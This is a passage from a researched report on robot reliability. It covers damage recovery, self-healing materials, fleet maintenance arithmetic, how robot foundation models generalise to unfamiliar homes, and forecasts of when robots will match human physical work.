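The search is fast because each trial also corrects the predictions for similar gaits. After one trial, ignoring measurement error, the new prediction for a gait x is P(x) + s(y − P(x₁)), where P is the speed in the simulation, x₁ is the gait the robot tried, y is the speed it measured, and s is the similarity between x and x₁, from 0 to 1. Suppose the simulation predicted 0.30 metres per second and the robot measured only 0.05. The prediction for a similar gait (s = 0.8) then drops from 0.28 to 0.08, so the robot need not try it. The prediction for a very different gait (s = 0.1) drops by only 0.025. Over several trials, a statistical model called a Gaussian process combines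 these corrections and tracks how uncertain each prediction is.

The team compared the gaits that the robot found with a standard hand-designed gait. These are the median speeds:

| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | Gait found by trial and error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
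| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the robot typically needed about a minute and eight trials to adapt. With two legs missing, it kept roughly half its best undamaged speed. The same method let a robot arm with eight joints drop a ball into a bin in under two minutes with each of 14 kinds of damage.

However, the robot has to stop working while it experiments. Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016), in *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*, avoided much of this downtime by having robots learn while they continued a task among obstacles. But although a six-legged robot can try a bad gait and only slow down, a heavier or less stable one might fall over and break something else.

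### Faster controllers

Most newer controllers learn to handle damage before it happens. During training in simulation, joints fail at random, and a neural network learns to recognise the failure from the mismatch between what it commanded and how the body moved. A robot trained this way doesn't need to run deliberate experiments after it is damaged. In simulation, the controller in *FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026) identified which of 12 joints was faulty in about 0.05 seconds.

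SkildAI's software, which Rivière and Denain mention as an example of compensation, was trained even more broadly. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a single controller on about 100,000 randomly generated bodies with legs or wheels. The controller is never told which body it is controlling and must work this out from up to 18 seconds of recent movement. When the researchers locked one knee of a four-legged robot, the robot tipped forwards, shifted its weight back and was walking on three legs within two or three seconds. When they cut off a robot's lower legs, it stepped on the spot for seven or eight seconds (tens of seconds, according to a caption) and then walked on the stumps with large swings of its thighs. A robot that had to balance on two legs without ankles fell at first but walked on its third attempt, because the controller kept a memory of the earlier falls.

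These demonstrations are impressive, but they come from the company that makes the software, and the paper gives no success rates for damaged physical robots. Its statistics are from simulation, where the controller covered an average of 96% of the distance to a goal on ten robot models it had never controlled, compared with 99% for controllers trained on each model.

Heavier robots have more difficulty compensating for damage because they have more mass to move and less spare motor power for the quick steps a small robot can use to recover. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) used a 68 kg four-legged robot whose controller set how often it stepped as well as the position of each joint. In simulation, the robot climbed stairs with a failed hip motor, still using the weak leg for support, and crossed ramps of up to 13° on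 three legs after a knee failed. The physical robot also kept walking after a knee motor lost power, but only on flat ground, because it had no system for seeing the terrain.

Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, got a physical robot over rocks on three legs. Their design has a separate small network for each type of failure and switches to the right one once the failure is diagnosed. With both hind legs disabled, the robot dragged itself along flat ground by its forelegs. A person steered it by joystick, so the tests covered walking but not choosing a route.

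But robots usually have to do more than walk. Zhong and colleagues put an arm on a four-legged robot, which had to pick an object off the floor and place it on a table. To reach forward and to the right, the robot normally leans that way, but it will fall if its front right leg has just failed. Their controller therefore limits any lean towards the damaged leg. The robot placed the object in 53 of 60 trials with a weakened joint, 47 of 60 with a dead joint, and 39 of 60 with a jammed joint, which the controller had not been trained on. With a jammed joint, success fell from 16 of 20 trials on the lowest table to 9 of 20 on the highest, partly because the controller didn't let the robot lean back far enough. The robot usually stayed on its feet even when it failed the task, which is the right priority for a machine that could fall on someone. All 180 trials involved a fault, so we can't tell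 from them how often a healthy robot would have failed.

Four-legged robots can compensate for single faults, often within seconds. The evidence is much thinner beyond that. A robot with 12 leg joints has 12 possible single failures but 66 possible pairs, and Zhong and colleagues did not attempt the pairs. Many of the tests also used healthy motors that software had switched off or locked. Skild AI's *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025) reports that this was true of the knees in its own demonstration. A gear that is really breaking up may grind, heat up and jam intermittently. Faults are also harder to compensate for on two legs than on four. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) reports that a method that corrects a simulated humanoid's joints one by one stopped working when a fault upset the balance of the whole body.

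Compensating for damage also puts more load on the remaining joints, which may wear out sooner. It is mainly useful for keeping a robot working long enough to finish a shift, put down what it is holding or get itself to a workshop.

### Materials that heal

Some materials, mostly soft polymers, can close a cut by themselves. Their long molecules form bonds that can break and form again. When the two cut faces touch, molecules drift across the boundary and link up, and the joint gets stronger over time as more of them cross. *A geometrically inspired constitutive framework for damage and intrinsic self-healing of elastomers* (2025) adds that the faces must meet soon after the damage, because the number of available links falls while the faces are apart. Unlike skin, a cut polymer does not grow new material to fill a gap.

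*Ultra-stretchable and Self-Healable Vitrimers with Tuneable Damping and Mechanical Response* (2025) compares its material with several others. The last column of the table below shows the weight that a strip one square centimetre in cross-section could hold, calculated from the healed strength.

| Material | Healing conditions | Share of strength recovered | Load on 1 cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitrimer | 1 hour at 20°C | 74% | 15 kg |
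| Vitrimer | 24 hours at 20°C | 96% | 20 kg |
| Supramolecular rubber | 3 hours at 40°C | 86% | 29 kg |
| Silicone with iron bonds | 48 hours at 25°C | 95% | 2 kg |
| UPyHCBA, a very soft polymer | 5 minutes at room temperature | about 100% | 40 g |

These materials regain a larger percentage of their strength than skin does, and much faster, but they are weak to begin with. The polymer that heals in five minutes could barely hold up an egg, while a human tendon of the same thickness would hold about a tonne. Heat can speed up healing. *Bioinspired underwater soft robots* (2025) describes a synthetic protein, modelled on the suckers of squid, that mends cuts and punctures within one second at 50°C and can serve as a gripper for fragile objects.

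Krings, McManigal and Markvicka (2025) built an artificial muscle that locates damage and then repairs it with heat. According to Notebookcheck, liquid metal sensors find a puncture, the muscle heats a layer of plastic to seal it within minutes, and the system then resets for the next time it is damaged.

Stiff materials can heal too. *Self-healing for the long haul* (Turicek, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a fibre composite of the general kind used in aircraft and wind turbines. The usual weakness of such composites is that their layers separate. The team printed a plastic onto the fibres and embedded small heaters, which melt the plastic so it flows into cracks and rebonds the layers. 3D Printing Industry reports that the material has healed over 1,000 times and that the team expects it to last for centuries, although one of the researchers founded the company that licenses the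 patent. The composite could make a good robot limb, but nobody has yet reported building one. Flight Safety Australia cautions that most self-healing systems recover only part of their original strength and add weight and complexity.

A repaired part rarely behaves exactly as it did before, so the robot has to relearn how it responds. In *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026) built a soft wrist that estimates the forces on it from how it bends. They cut it with scissors, melted parts of it and glued it back together, and each change made the estimates less accurate. They had already measured dozens of similar parts, many with known cuts and burns. After new damage, the system takes a few seconds of readings against a known force or weight and finds the combination of known damage patterns that best fits them. This reduced the error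 by 90%, and the wrist adapted in under a minute, although people did the physical repair.

Self-healing research concentrates on soft robots because healing matters most where parts are fragile. Avtges and colleagues note that soft actuators often last only hours or even minutes of continuous use, while ordinary electric motors can last many times longer. No material in this group can repair a burnt-out motor, a chipped gear or a failed circuit board, which are common reasons for an ordinary robot to stop working.

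### Robots that replace their own parts

A robot made of identical pieces could replace a broken piece instead of healing it. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes such pieces, called Truss Links, which were built at Columbia University. Each is a motorised bar that weighs 280 grams and extends from 28 to 43 centimetres. A magnetic ball at each end turns freely, so bars can join at almost any angle. When a bar contracts fully, it pulls its magnets inside and detaches. The designers programmed each bar to do this when its battery runs low, so a dead bar drops off by itself.

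A single bar can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main experiment, six bars formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined and folded into a pyramid with four corners. The pyramid then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which helped it move down a slope over 66% faster.

To test repair, the team had the pyramid replace this stick. It first attached itself to a spare stick nearby. The old stick then let go and rolled away, and the pyramid toppled over twice to get into position, lifted the spare and swung it into place. It was walking again after a little over six minutes. In other tests, robots fell off a 30-centimetre ledge, broke apart and reassembled, though several attempts failed.

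The researchers' rule for what they call robot metabolism allows a robot to take in only energy and more modules, and to get physical help only from robots of the same kind. The hardware followed this rule, but an operator steered every physical test from a keyboard. Folding the first pyramid took 37 attempts while the team adjusted the course. In 2,000 simulated runs with random commands, the bars never formed a pyramid. The repair test also required a slope and a working spare within reach.

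The main obstacle to building robots from interchangeable parts is that engineers would have to give up the specialised parts that make ordinary robots good at their jobs, such as large motors at the hip and tiny ones in the fingers. Robots with more specialised parts need more kinds of spare. Each bar in a Truss Link robot costs over $200 in parts and does little except crawl, and joints where more than four bar ends meet tend to fail because the magnets cannot hold the weight. The robot also does not make its own spares. Wyder and colleagues argue that people will eventually be unable to maintain the growing number of robots, which raises the larger question of whether machines could run their own repair and supply.

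### What machines have instead of healing

For now, the practical substitute for healing in robots is replacing damaged parts. A technician can replace a robot's broken forearm and restore its full strength in hours, while a person's broken forearm takes weeks to heal. The replacement leaves no scar, and the age of the rest of the machine hardly matters. Software is even easier to restore. If a robot is crushed, its owner can copy everything it learned into another body, which nobody can do with an injured surgeon's skills.

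Manufacturers can also learn from one robot's failure and improve all the others, whereas human bodies can't be redesigned. The humanoid maker Figure AI did this after its Figure 02 robot worked at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the forearm was the part that failed most. Three joints, their wiring and a circuit board had to fit into a small, hot space. In the next model, the company removed the circuit board and moving cables and connected each wrist motor's controller directly to the main computer.

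Robots in a fleet might also share skills. NVIDIA, a partner of Skild AI, writes that experience from customers' robots can improve the shared model where contracts allow it. This is a supplier's claim about what is possible, and it doesn't establish that robots fail less often. However, a thousand robots with the same software and the same wrist cable can all develop the same fault.

A robot does not need to heal if somebody can repair it quickly and cheaply, but healing still has two advantages. It repairs small damage that nobody has noticed, whereas machines need inspections to find a crack before it spreads. Jason Patrick, one of the inventors of the self-healing composite, told 3D Printing Industry that fewer manual inspections would be among the material's main savings. Healing also works anywhere, while a technician has to be able to reach the robot.

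### How often robots break down

The cost of keeping a robot repaired depends largely on its mean time between failures, and published figures vary widely. Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy's *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (2005) found mean times between failures of 6 to 20 hours across 15 models of ground robot that rescuers and soldiers had used in the field. Makers of fixed industrial arms commonly advertise tens of thousands of hours, but those arms are bolted down in controlled places, and the advertised figure may leave out the grippers, hoses and cables, which wear out sooner. The field robots are also two decades old, so neither figure is a good guide to a modern humanoid.

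Figure 02's time at BMW is one of the few long factory trials of a humanoid robot. The robot loaded sheet-metal parts for welding in ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. According to BMW Group, it handled more than 90,000 parts in around 1,250 operating hours. Figure AI's targets were to place over 99% of loads correctly and to need no interventions in a shift, but the company does not report in its account how often the robot met them. It also describes hardware failures as "minimal" without giving a number, so outsiders cannot calculate the mean time between failures.

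Even 1,250 hours without a failure would have been weak evidence of reliability. If failures occur at a constant rate, the chance of such a run is e^(−1250/M), where M is the true mean time between failures in hours. That chance is still 5% when M is only 417. To show with 95% confidence that a humanoid averages at least 5,000 hours between failures, a company would need about 15,000 hours without one, twelve times as long.

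### A fleet of a thousand robots

These figures can be used to estimate how many people are needed. Availability is the mean time between failures divided by the sum of that time and the repair time, which includes waiting for a technician and for parts. For example, a company might have 1,000 robots that run day and night, each working for 500 hours between failures and then out of service for 8 hours. Availability is 500/508, or 98.4%, so about 16 robots are out of service at any moment. Each robot breaks down once every 508 hours, so the fleet has 1,000/508 breakdowns an hour, or about two. If each takes two hours of a technician's labour, about four technicians are busy at any moment.

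The table shows the same fleet with other failure rates. The repair time and labour stay the same.

| Mean time between failures | Availability | Breakdowns per hour | Technicians always busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 71.4% | 36 | 71 |
| 500 hours | 98.4% | 2 | 4 |
| 5,000 hours | 99.8% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 50,000 hours | 99.98% | 0.02 | 0.04 |

If its robots run for 20 hours between failures, the company needs one technician for every ten working robots, which would cancel much of the saving in labour. At 500 hours, it needs one for every 250. Longer intervals barely increase the share of time robots are available, but repair costs keep falling in proportion to the number of failures.

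Keeping four technicians on duty every hour of the week takes about 17 employees working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Breakdowns also come in bunches. If they arrive at random and some repairs take much longer than others, each broken robot would wait about ten extra hours on average with four technicians on duty, and about one hour with five. A fault shared by many robots would overwhelm either team. If a bad batch of wrist cables disabled 100 robots in a day, the repairs would take 200 hours of labour, or about two days of round-the-clock work for a team of four that is already fully occupied. The wages of people who watch or assist the robots are an additional cost.

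Distance changes the result more than anything else. If the same robots worked on the sea bed, and a ship needed 30 days to bring each broken one up, repair it and return it, availability would fall to 500/1,220 hours, or 41%. If the damaged robots could keep working at half speed during those 30 days, without a second failure, the fleet would do about 70% of its full work.

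## How well do robots cope with places, objects and tasks they have not met?

A fully working robot can fail because a drawer has an unusual handle. By late 2026, the best robots could do simple housework in homes that were new to them, but a large share of their attempts failed.

### From camera images to movements

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes how the American start-up Physical Intelligence built a robot foundation model. The company started with a model that had already learned from the web to connect pictures with words, then trained it further in two stages.

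In the first stage, the model learned from a mix that included recordings of wheeled, two-armed robots tidying homes, recordings of other robots in homes and laboratories, captioned pictures, and scenes labelled with a sensible next step, such as "pick up the pillow". Software converted all of this, including the robots' movements, into tokens, so the model could learn to move the way a language model learns to write, by predicting the next token. In the second stage, the team concentrated on household work and added a smaller network, the action expert, which produces smooth movements faster than the model could by generating tokens one at a time.

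The robot learns its movements by imitating a demonstrator. Training adjusts the model to maximise the average of log π(a | o, ℓ), where π is the probability that the model gives to the demonstrator's next movement, a, given the camera and joint readings, o, and the instruction, ℓ.

Suppose a person then tells the robot to clean the bedroom. The model first uses the camera images and joint positions to produce a smaller instruction in words, perhaps "pick up the pillow". The action expert then starts with random numbers and refines them in ten rounds into a plan for the next second of movement. It learned to do this in training by recovering real movements from versions blended with random noise. The plan consists of 50 successive targets for the arms, grippers, torso and wheels. Simple controllers drive the motors towards these targets, and no separate program plans a path or checks for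 collisions. The robot then takes new pictures and repeats the process.

A familiar task is easier because the images closely resemble the training examples. In a new home, the model has to generalise at several levels at once. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) gives the example of a robot that must pick up an unfamiliar spoon by the handle and an unfamiliar plate by the edge, and also work out that shoes don't belong on the bed.

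Mistakes also lead to further mistakes. If the gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left, the next image may show a situation that was not in the demonstrations, and the model's next movement is likely to be worse. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) lists these compounding errors, along with varied and unfamiliar conditions, among the reasons robots that can perform a skill often can't perform it dependably.

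### Epoch AI's grades in February 2026

Rivière and Denain, whose assessment the research group Epoch AI published in February 2026, placed 14 tasks in five grades of readiness.

| Grade | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills, with severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
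| Validated in lab | Most of the skills work fairly reliably in controlled places | Sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work in a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the work commercially and have proven their value | Picking and placing warehouse goods; manoeuvring under water |

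All three navigation tasks were in the top two grades, but warehouse picking was the only one of the 11 object-handling tasks to reach them. Rivière and Denain attribute the difference mainly to navigation's greater tolerance for small errors.

Reliability also depended heavily on how much the work varied. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no interventions. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded around 52% of the time on average in the "Robot Olympics", which included turning a key and spreading peanut butter. Napkins are nearly identical, while each Olympic task required a different skill and some required great precision.

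Neither figure measures how well the robots cope with tasks or objects they have not met. The company had trained them on the Olympic events, using under nine hours of recordings for most tasks. Rivière and Denain suspected that the training had also included the same locks used in the demonstration, because the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole.

### The π0.5 experiment in unseen homes

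Black and colleagues tested transfer directly. They collected about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework in about 100 homes. These recordings supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first training stage.

They then tested the robots in three real homes that were not in the training data, and ran controlled comparisons in mock kitchens and bedrooms. In the real homes, the robot had to put dishes in a sink, put an object away in a drawer and put clothes in a laundry basket. In the mock rooms, it also had to make a bed. The robot usually had ten attempts at each task, and many tasks took two to five minutes.

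The scores were percentages of points, not of finished jobs. In the dishes task, the robot earned one point for picking up each of four items and another for placing it in the sink. A robot that picked up all four and dropped them on the floor would score 50%. The team also left out attempts it had cancelled because of robot faults, lack of time or other causes. Both choices are reasonable for comparing models, but they make the robot look more dependable than a householder would find it.

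To measure the effect of variety, the researchers trained versions of the model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, keeping the number of examples the same. Scores generally rose with the number of locations. The 104-location version had never seen the test homes, but it did about as well as a model trained on recordings from them. So for these tasks, the robot would probably have made most of its remaining errors in a familiar home too. π0.5 also scored well above π0, the company's previous model.

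Much of this transfer came from data recorded on other kinds of robot. In a separate test, the robot had to put specified objects in a drawer, including types absent from its training, such as a funnel, a pill bottle and safety goggles. It succeeded with these unfamiliar types 94% of the time. Success fell to 74% when the researchers left out the web data, to 49% without the laboratory recordings of other robots, and to 31% without the recordings of fixed arms in other homes. The full model scored 83% with familiar types of object, but that test also included putting things in a sink, so the two figures are not comparable.

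The robot had particular trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and cabinets that were hard to open. Sometimes its own arm blocked its view of the spill it was wiping, and sometimes it opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away. The experiment tested the robot in new places and with new objects, but not on new kinds of task, because all four household tasks were in the training data.

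### Newer models and new tasks

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, which is still the newest numbered model on the company's list of releases. The team labelled its recordings with their speed, quality and any mistakes, so the model could learn from clumsy attempts without copying them. When the robot works, its instructions specify the highest quality and no mistakes. A second model can generate a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which gives the robot a visual target.

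In one test, π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of long, heavy industrial arms and succeeded 80% of the time, although the team had no recordings of those arms folding laundry. Ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time. This is a remarkable result for transfer between robots, but the operators would presumably have folded almost every shirt with their own hands.

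The model could also do some short new tasks immediately, such as pressing the plunger of a French press. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer from a single instruction, but it could when a person talked it through each step. The researchers then trained a planner on the coaching sessions for five new tasks, without recording any new movements, and the robot did about as well without the coach.

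Success rates were often above 90% for tasks in the training data, and between 60% and 80% for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to establish whether something is new when the dataset is so large. The robot recordings contained no air-fryer tasks, for example, but similar appliances appeared in human recordings and outside datasets.

Figure used a stricter measure for its Helix 2.5 model in September 2026, counting an attempt as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's humanoids succeeded in 56% of attempts to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. This success rate is probably a better guide than π0.5's points to what a buyer would experience, and it comes from ten times as many real homes.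 A household robot that leaves nearly half its jobs unfinished would need someone nearby.

These results change some of Epoch AI's grades:

- **Folding laundry** should move up from "validated in lab" to "pilot deployment". RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a robot using the company's π0.6 model ran autonomously 92% of the time at a working laundry.
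- **Cooking** now fits "significant limits in lab" better than "early research stage". In February, people still did the peeling and cutting in the most advanced demonstrations, and no robot had learned new recipes from a few examples. π0.7 can peel vegetables, slice a courgette and learn to use appliances from spoken coaching. It has not cooked a full range of meals.
- **Taking out the trash** keeps its grade, but one of the reasons for it is out of date. No robot had removed a bag from an indoor bin, and π0.7 can now replace one. Carrying the bag to an outdoor bin was not part of that test.
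- **Tidying a bedroom** also stays where it was. Figure had shown no transfer to new homes in February and now has, but 56% is not good enough for regular service.

π0.7 also followed sequences of three to six instructions in four unfamiliar kitchens. That is progress towards cleaning a kitchen, though still short of loading the dishwasher, putting everything away and wiping the surfaces after a meal. None of these results affects the low grades for assembling furniture or connecting cables inside a computer.

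### When a camera fails

A robot may also meet unfamiliar conditions when its own equipment fails. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T model on simulated tasks using a robot arm with one camera facing the scene and another on its wrist. With both cameras working, the models succeeded in roughly 95% of attempts or more. The researchers then made one camera go black or freeze on an old image.

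When the wrist camera was black from the start, success fell to 13% for π0.5 and 12% for GR00T. When it was frozen, neither model succeeded in more than 3.6% of attempts. Losing the scene camera reduced success less. π0.5 still succeeded in 29% of attempts and GR00T in 52% when that camera was black, but both fell below 10% when it was frozen.

A frozen image is also more dangerous than a black one, because the robot keeps acting on an outdated picture. In one group of tasks, π0.5 pressed against something with a sustained force of over 100 newtons in 36% of attempts when the wrist camera's image was frozen, and in none when it was black. It disturbed other objects in 43% of attempts with the frozen image and 5% with the black one.

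The team repeated the test with π0.5 on a real arm that had to put a block in a bowl. π0.5 succeeded in all ten attempts with working cameras, nine when the scene camera's image was black, five when it was frozen, and none when the wrist camera's image was black or frozen. In two of the nine successes with a black scene image, the arm also touched something it should have avoided, which a simple success rate does not count.

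Training the models on blacked-out images raised success in some conditions but sometimes increased unwanted contact. A simpler precaution would be a separate program that detects when a camera has stopped sending new images and brings the arm to a safe stop. Unlike a person, who can often finish a job by touch in the dark, the robot would leave it unfinished, but it would be less likely to hit anyone.

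Scores also vary greatly between benchmarks. AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* lists the original π0.5 at 20.5% on the MolmoSpaces benchmark, and a compressed version from another company at 30.8%. Suh and colleagues started from about 95% with versions of the same model on different tasks. Independent tests with real robots would help settle which figures to believe, but they are expensive. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that each physical trial needs hardware and someone to reset the scene.

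### Fifty steps in a row

Most useful jobs have many steps, so small failure rates add up. If a job has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and a single failure ruins the job, the chance of finishing is pⁿ. A robot that succeeds at 99% of steps would finish about 60% of 50-step jobs. At 99.9% per step, it would finish about 95%. To finish 99%, it would need to succeed at 99.98% of steps.

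The napkin-folding robot avoided this problem because each napkin was a separate job. If one bad fold had ruined a whole batch of 50, a robot that folded 99.4% of napkins successfully would have completed only 74% of the batches.

The same formula shows how much more reliable household robots need to become. If each job in Figure's test had 20 steps, a 56% success rate would mean that about 97% of steps succeeded. To finish 99% of the jobs, the robot would have to succeed at 99.95% of steps, cutting its failure rate per step by a factor of almost 60.

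People also fumble, but they usually notice and try again. If a robot does the same, its chance of completing a step rises from p to p + (1 − p)dp, where d is the share of failures it detects in time to try once more. The table shows the chance of finishing a 50-step job.

| Success per attempt at a step | No retries | Detects half of failures | Detects 90% | Detects all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 6% | 38% | 61% |
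| 99% | 61% | 78% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 98% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

When a robot completes each step of a task correctly 99% of the time, detecting nine out of ten failures helps almost as much as making every step ten times more reliable. This is encouraging because noticing that a cup is still on the counter may be much easier than never failing to pick it up.

However, the calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. A robot that slipped because it misjudged an odd handle will probably slip again if it repeats the same movement. Some mistakes also can't be fixed by retrying, such as dropping a glass or, as Rivière and Denain note, overcooking food. Monitors can also raise false alarms. If a monitor wrongly interrupts 2% of good steps, it will stop a 50-step job about once.

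Agia developed a monitor that checks for two signs of failure. Robots of this kind plan a short sequence of movements but replan before finishing it, so successive plans overlap. If the overlapping parts keep disagreeing, the robot is probably behaving erratically. A robot can also do the wrong thing consistently, so the second sign is a lack of progress on the task, which a vision-language model checks for. This check might catch a robot that keeps opening and closing the same drawer. The monitor doesn't need to be trained on recordings of earlier failures.

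Agia also worked on a planner that aims to prevent failures by choosing each step with the later ones in mind. It estimates the chance that each step will succeed, multiplies the estimates, and looks for the sequence of actions with the highest product. For instance, a robot that needs a hook to pull something off a shelf should pick up the hook by its handle, even if the other end is easier to grasp.

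General AI models can act as monitors too, but a poor monitor does more harm than good. Anthropic found that earlier models took away most of a robot policy's usefulness when they supervised it. The strongest current models improve results on tasks the policy cannot do alone.

### Where better transfer might come from

Roboticists disagree about how to make robots more dependable in unfamiliar conditions. Some think robots mainly need more data and larger models, as language models did. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi (2026) trained a model on 100,000 hours of manual work in more than 1,700 settings. People can record this kind of data without a robot, using hand-held grippers. Xiaomi then added a smaller amount of robot data, including over 7,200 hours from real homes. The model's error in predicting movements fell steadily as the data and the model grew. This is good evidence that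 scale helps, but prediction error doesn't measure how often a robot fails at a job, and steady improvement may still be too slow to reach 99.9% reliability per step.

The kind of data seems to matter at least as much as the amount. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the most varied fifth of its robot data and another without a random fifth. The first did much worse on new tasks, although both had the same amount of data. So a company may gain little from recording the same kitchen for another thousand hours. Ai and colleagues also found that adding lower-quality recordings could make a model worse unless labels identified their quality.

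Simulation can easily supply variety, and it has worked best for legged movement. The controller that could walk on damaged limbs learned from about 100,000 simulated bodies. Rivière and Denain note that navigation skills learned in simulation also transfer well to real robots, since navigation involves no contact forces. Handling objects is more difficult because the simulator must reproduce friction, bending and slipping. Skild AI, which trains its models on large-scale simulation, has shown a robot putting earphones into their case, but not that the skill transfers to other objects. In Suh and colleagues' tests with a black scene camera, π0.5 succeeded in 29% of simulated attempts but nine out of ten real ones. The tasks and robots were different, so this was not a direct test of the simulator, but failure rates in simulation may be a poor guide to real ones.

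Figure's home trials are the most striking evidence that robots can learn from people. The model completed 56% of the household tasks with the company's data on human behaviour and 9% without it. If each task had 20 steps, the success rate per step would have risen from about 89% to 97%. In research from December 2025, Physical Intelligence also studied how robot models become able to learn from human video as they grow.

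These results weaken but do not refute Rodney Brooks's case against training humanoids on recordings of people. Brooks objected that video doesn't capture touch, and a robot can handle towels, blankets and scattered toys with a clumsy grip. A stronger test would use a task that depends on touch, such as starting a nut on a bolt. Figure's comparison also comes from the company itself and measures the value of one dataset in one training recipe.

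Other researchers want to build more structure into the robot, such as separate programs for planning a job, choosing a grasp and checking whether a movement is physically possible. Black and colleagues acknowledge that such systems had already worked in new homes, but only for a narrow range of tasks such as picking up objects. Their experiments suggest that structure works best when the robot learns it. Their model, π0.5, did best when it divided a job into smaller instructions. A version that was trained on such instructions but didn't produce them while working came second, so much of the benefit came from the training examples. Theiteration that did worst took its instructions from GPT-4, a general language model without robot training. Similarly, Anthropic found that AI models handled objects far better by directing a pretrained robot policy than by controlling the arm themselves.

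The most capable systems combine these approaches. π0.7 learned from robots, human video and the web, and it also uses generated pictures of its next goal, a form of built-in structure. Those pictures were critical to its success in one test, where the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge after training only on the reverse. The evidence is strongest for varied data, because it comes from controlled comparisons in both π0.5 and π0.7. But none of these experiments shows a robot finishing 99% of unfamiliar household jobs, so it is unclear whether more variety alone would be enough.

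Companies that use these models still have good reason to train them for their specific jobs. When Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers in October 2026, it let them upload their own data and fine-tune a model before putting it on their robots.

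## When might machines match humans at physical work?

Forecasts of when machines will match people at physical work range from two years to never, partly because forecasters have different achievements in mind. Some mean a robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and others mean machines that could keep mines and power stations running after every human had died.

### Coffee, surgery and housework

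In 2007 Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, predicted that robots would never be able to make a cup of coffee. Forecasters have since turned the remark into a test, in which a robot must enter a house it has never seen, find the kitchen, work out which tools and ingredients it needs, and make the coffee. This is easy for people, but it requires handling unfamiliar objects and completing a long series of steps, and robots still often fail at both.

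In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) when robots would pass a strict version of the test. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events). According to Imnovation's *The Dawn of Intelligent Robotics and the Shift in How We Work*, the robot had to brew a cup without error in three different places, each as complicated as an ordinary home, and the experts expected robots to do this reliably from 2034. Interactive Brokers, an investment firm, gives 2034 as the median forecast, so about half of the experts expected it to take longer.

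In the panel's next round, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), members estimated when AI would outperform strong professionals at nearly all the desk work in every mainly non-physical job. The experts' median was 2050, but they gave a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 25% chance of later than 2065, assuming it happened this century. The question left out physical work, but someone who doesn't expect AI to outperform accountants until 2050 would probably not expect machines to match plumbers sooner.

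Traders in Manifold's *Will a robot be created that is capable of passing...*, a small play-money prediction market, put the chance of a robot passing the coffee test before 2029 at 73%. Part of the difference from the experts' estimate probably comes from the wording, because one successful cup might settle the market, while the experts were judging a robot that succeeds dependably. Suppose a robot succeeds in 20% of unfamiliar kitchens. Its makers have an 89% chance of filming at least one success in ten kitchens, but the robot has less than a 1% chance of succeeding in three in a row. To have a 90% chance of three in a row, it must succeed in 96.5% of kitchens.

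Imnovation reports that the panel also expected a machine to complete an appendectomy without human intervention by 2040. A robot might be able to do this years before it is allowed to, because regulators would have to approve the operation, someone would have to settle who is liable if the patient dies, and surgeons might object.

Other forecasts also include a price. In Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot...*, 112 forecasters gave a 74% chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video would be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030. Unitree's G1 humanoid already costs less than $15,000, but combining a low price with real ability is harder. In World Economic Forum's *'The hardest advances in robotics are behind us'* (2026), the MIT roboticist Daniela Rus says she can offer a robot that washes dishes or folds clothes, "but it might cost you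 half a million dollars".

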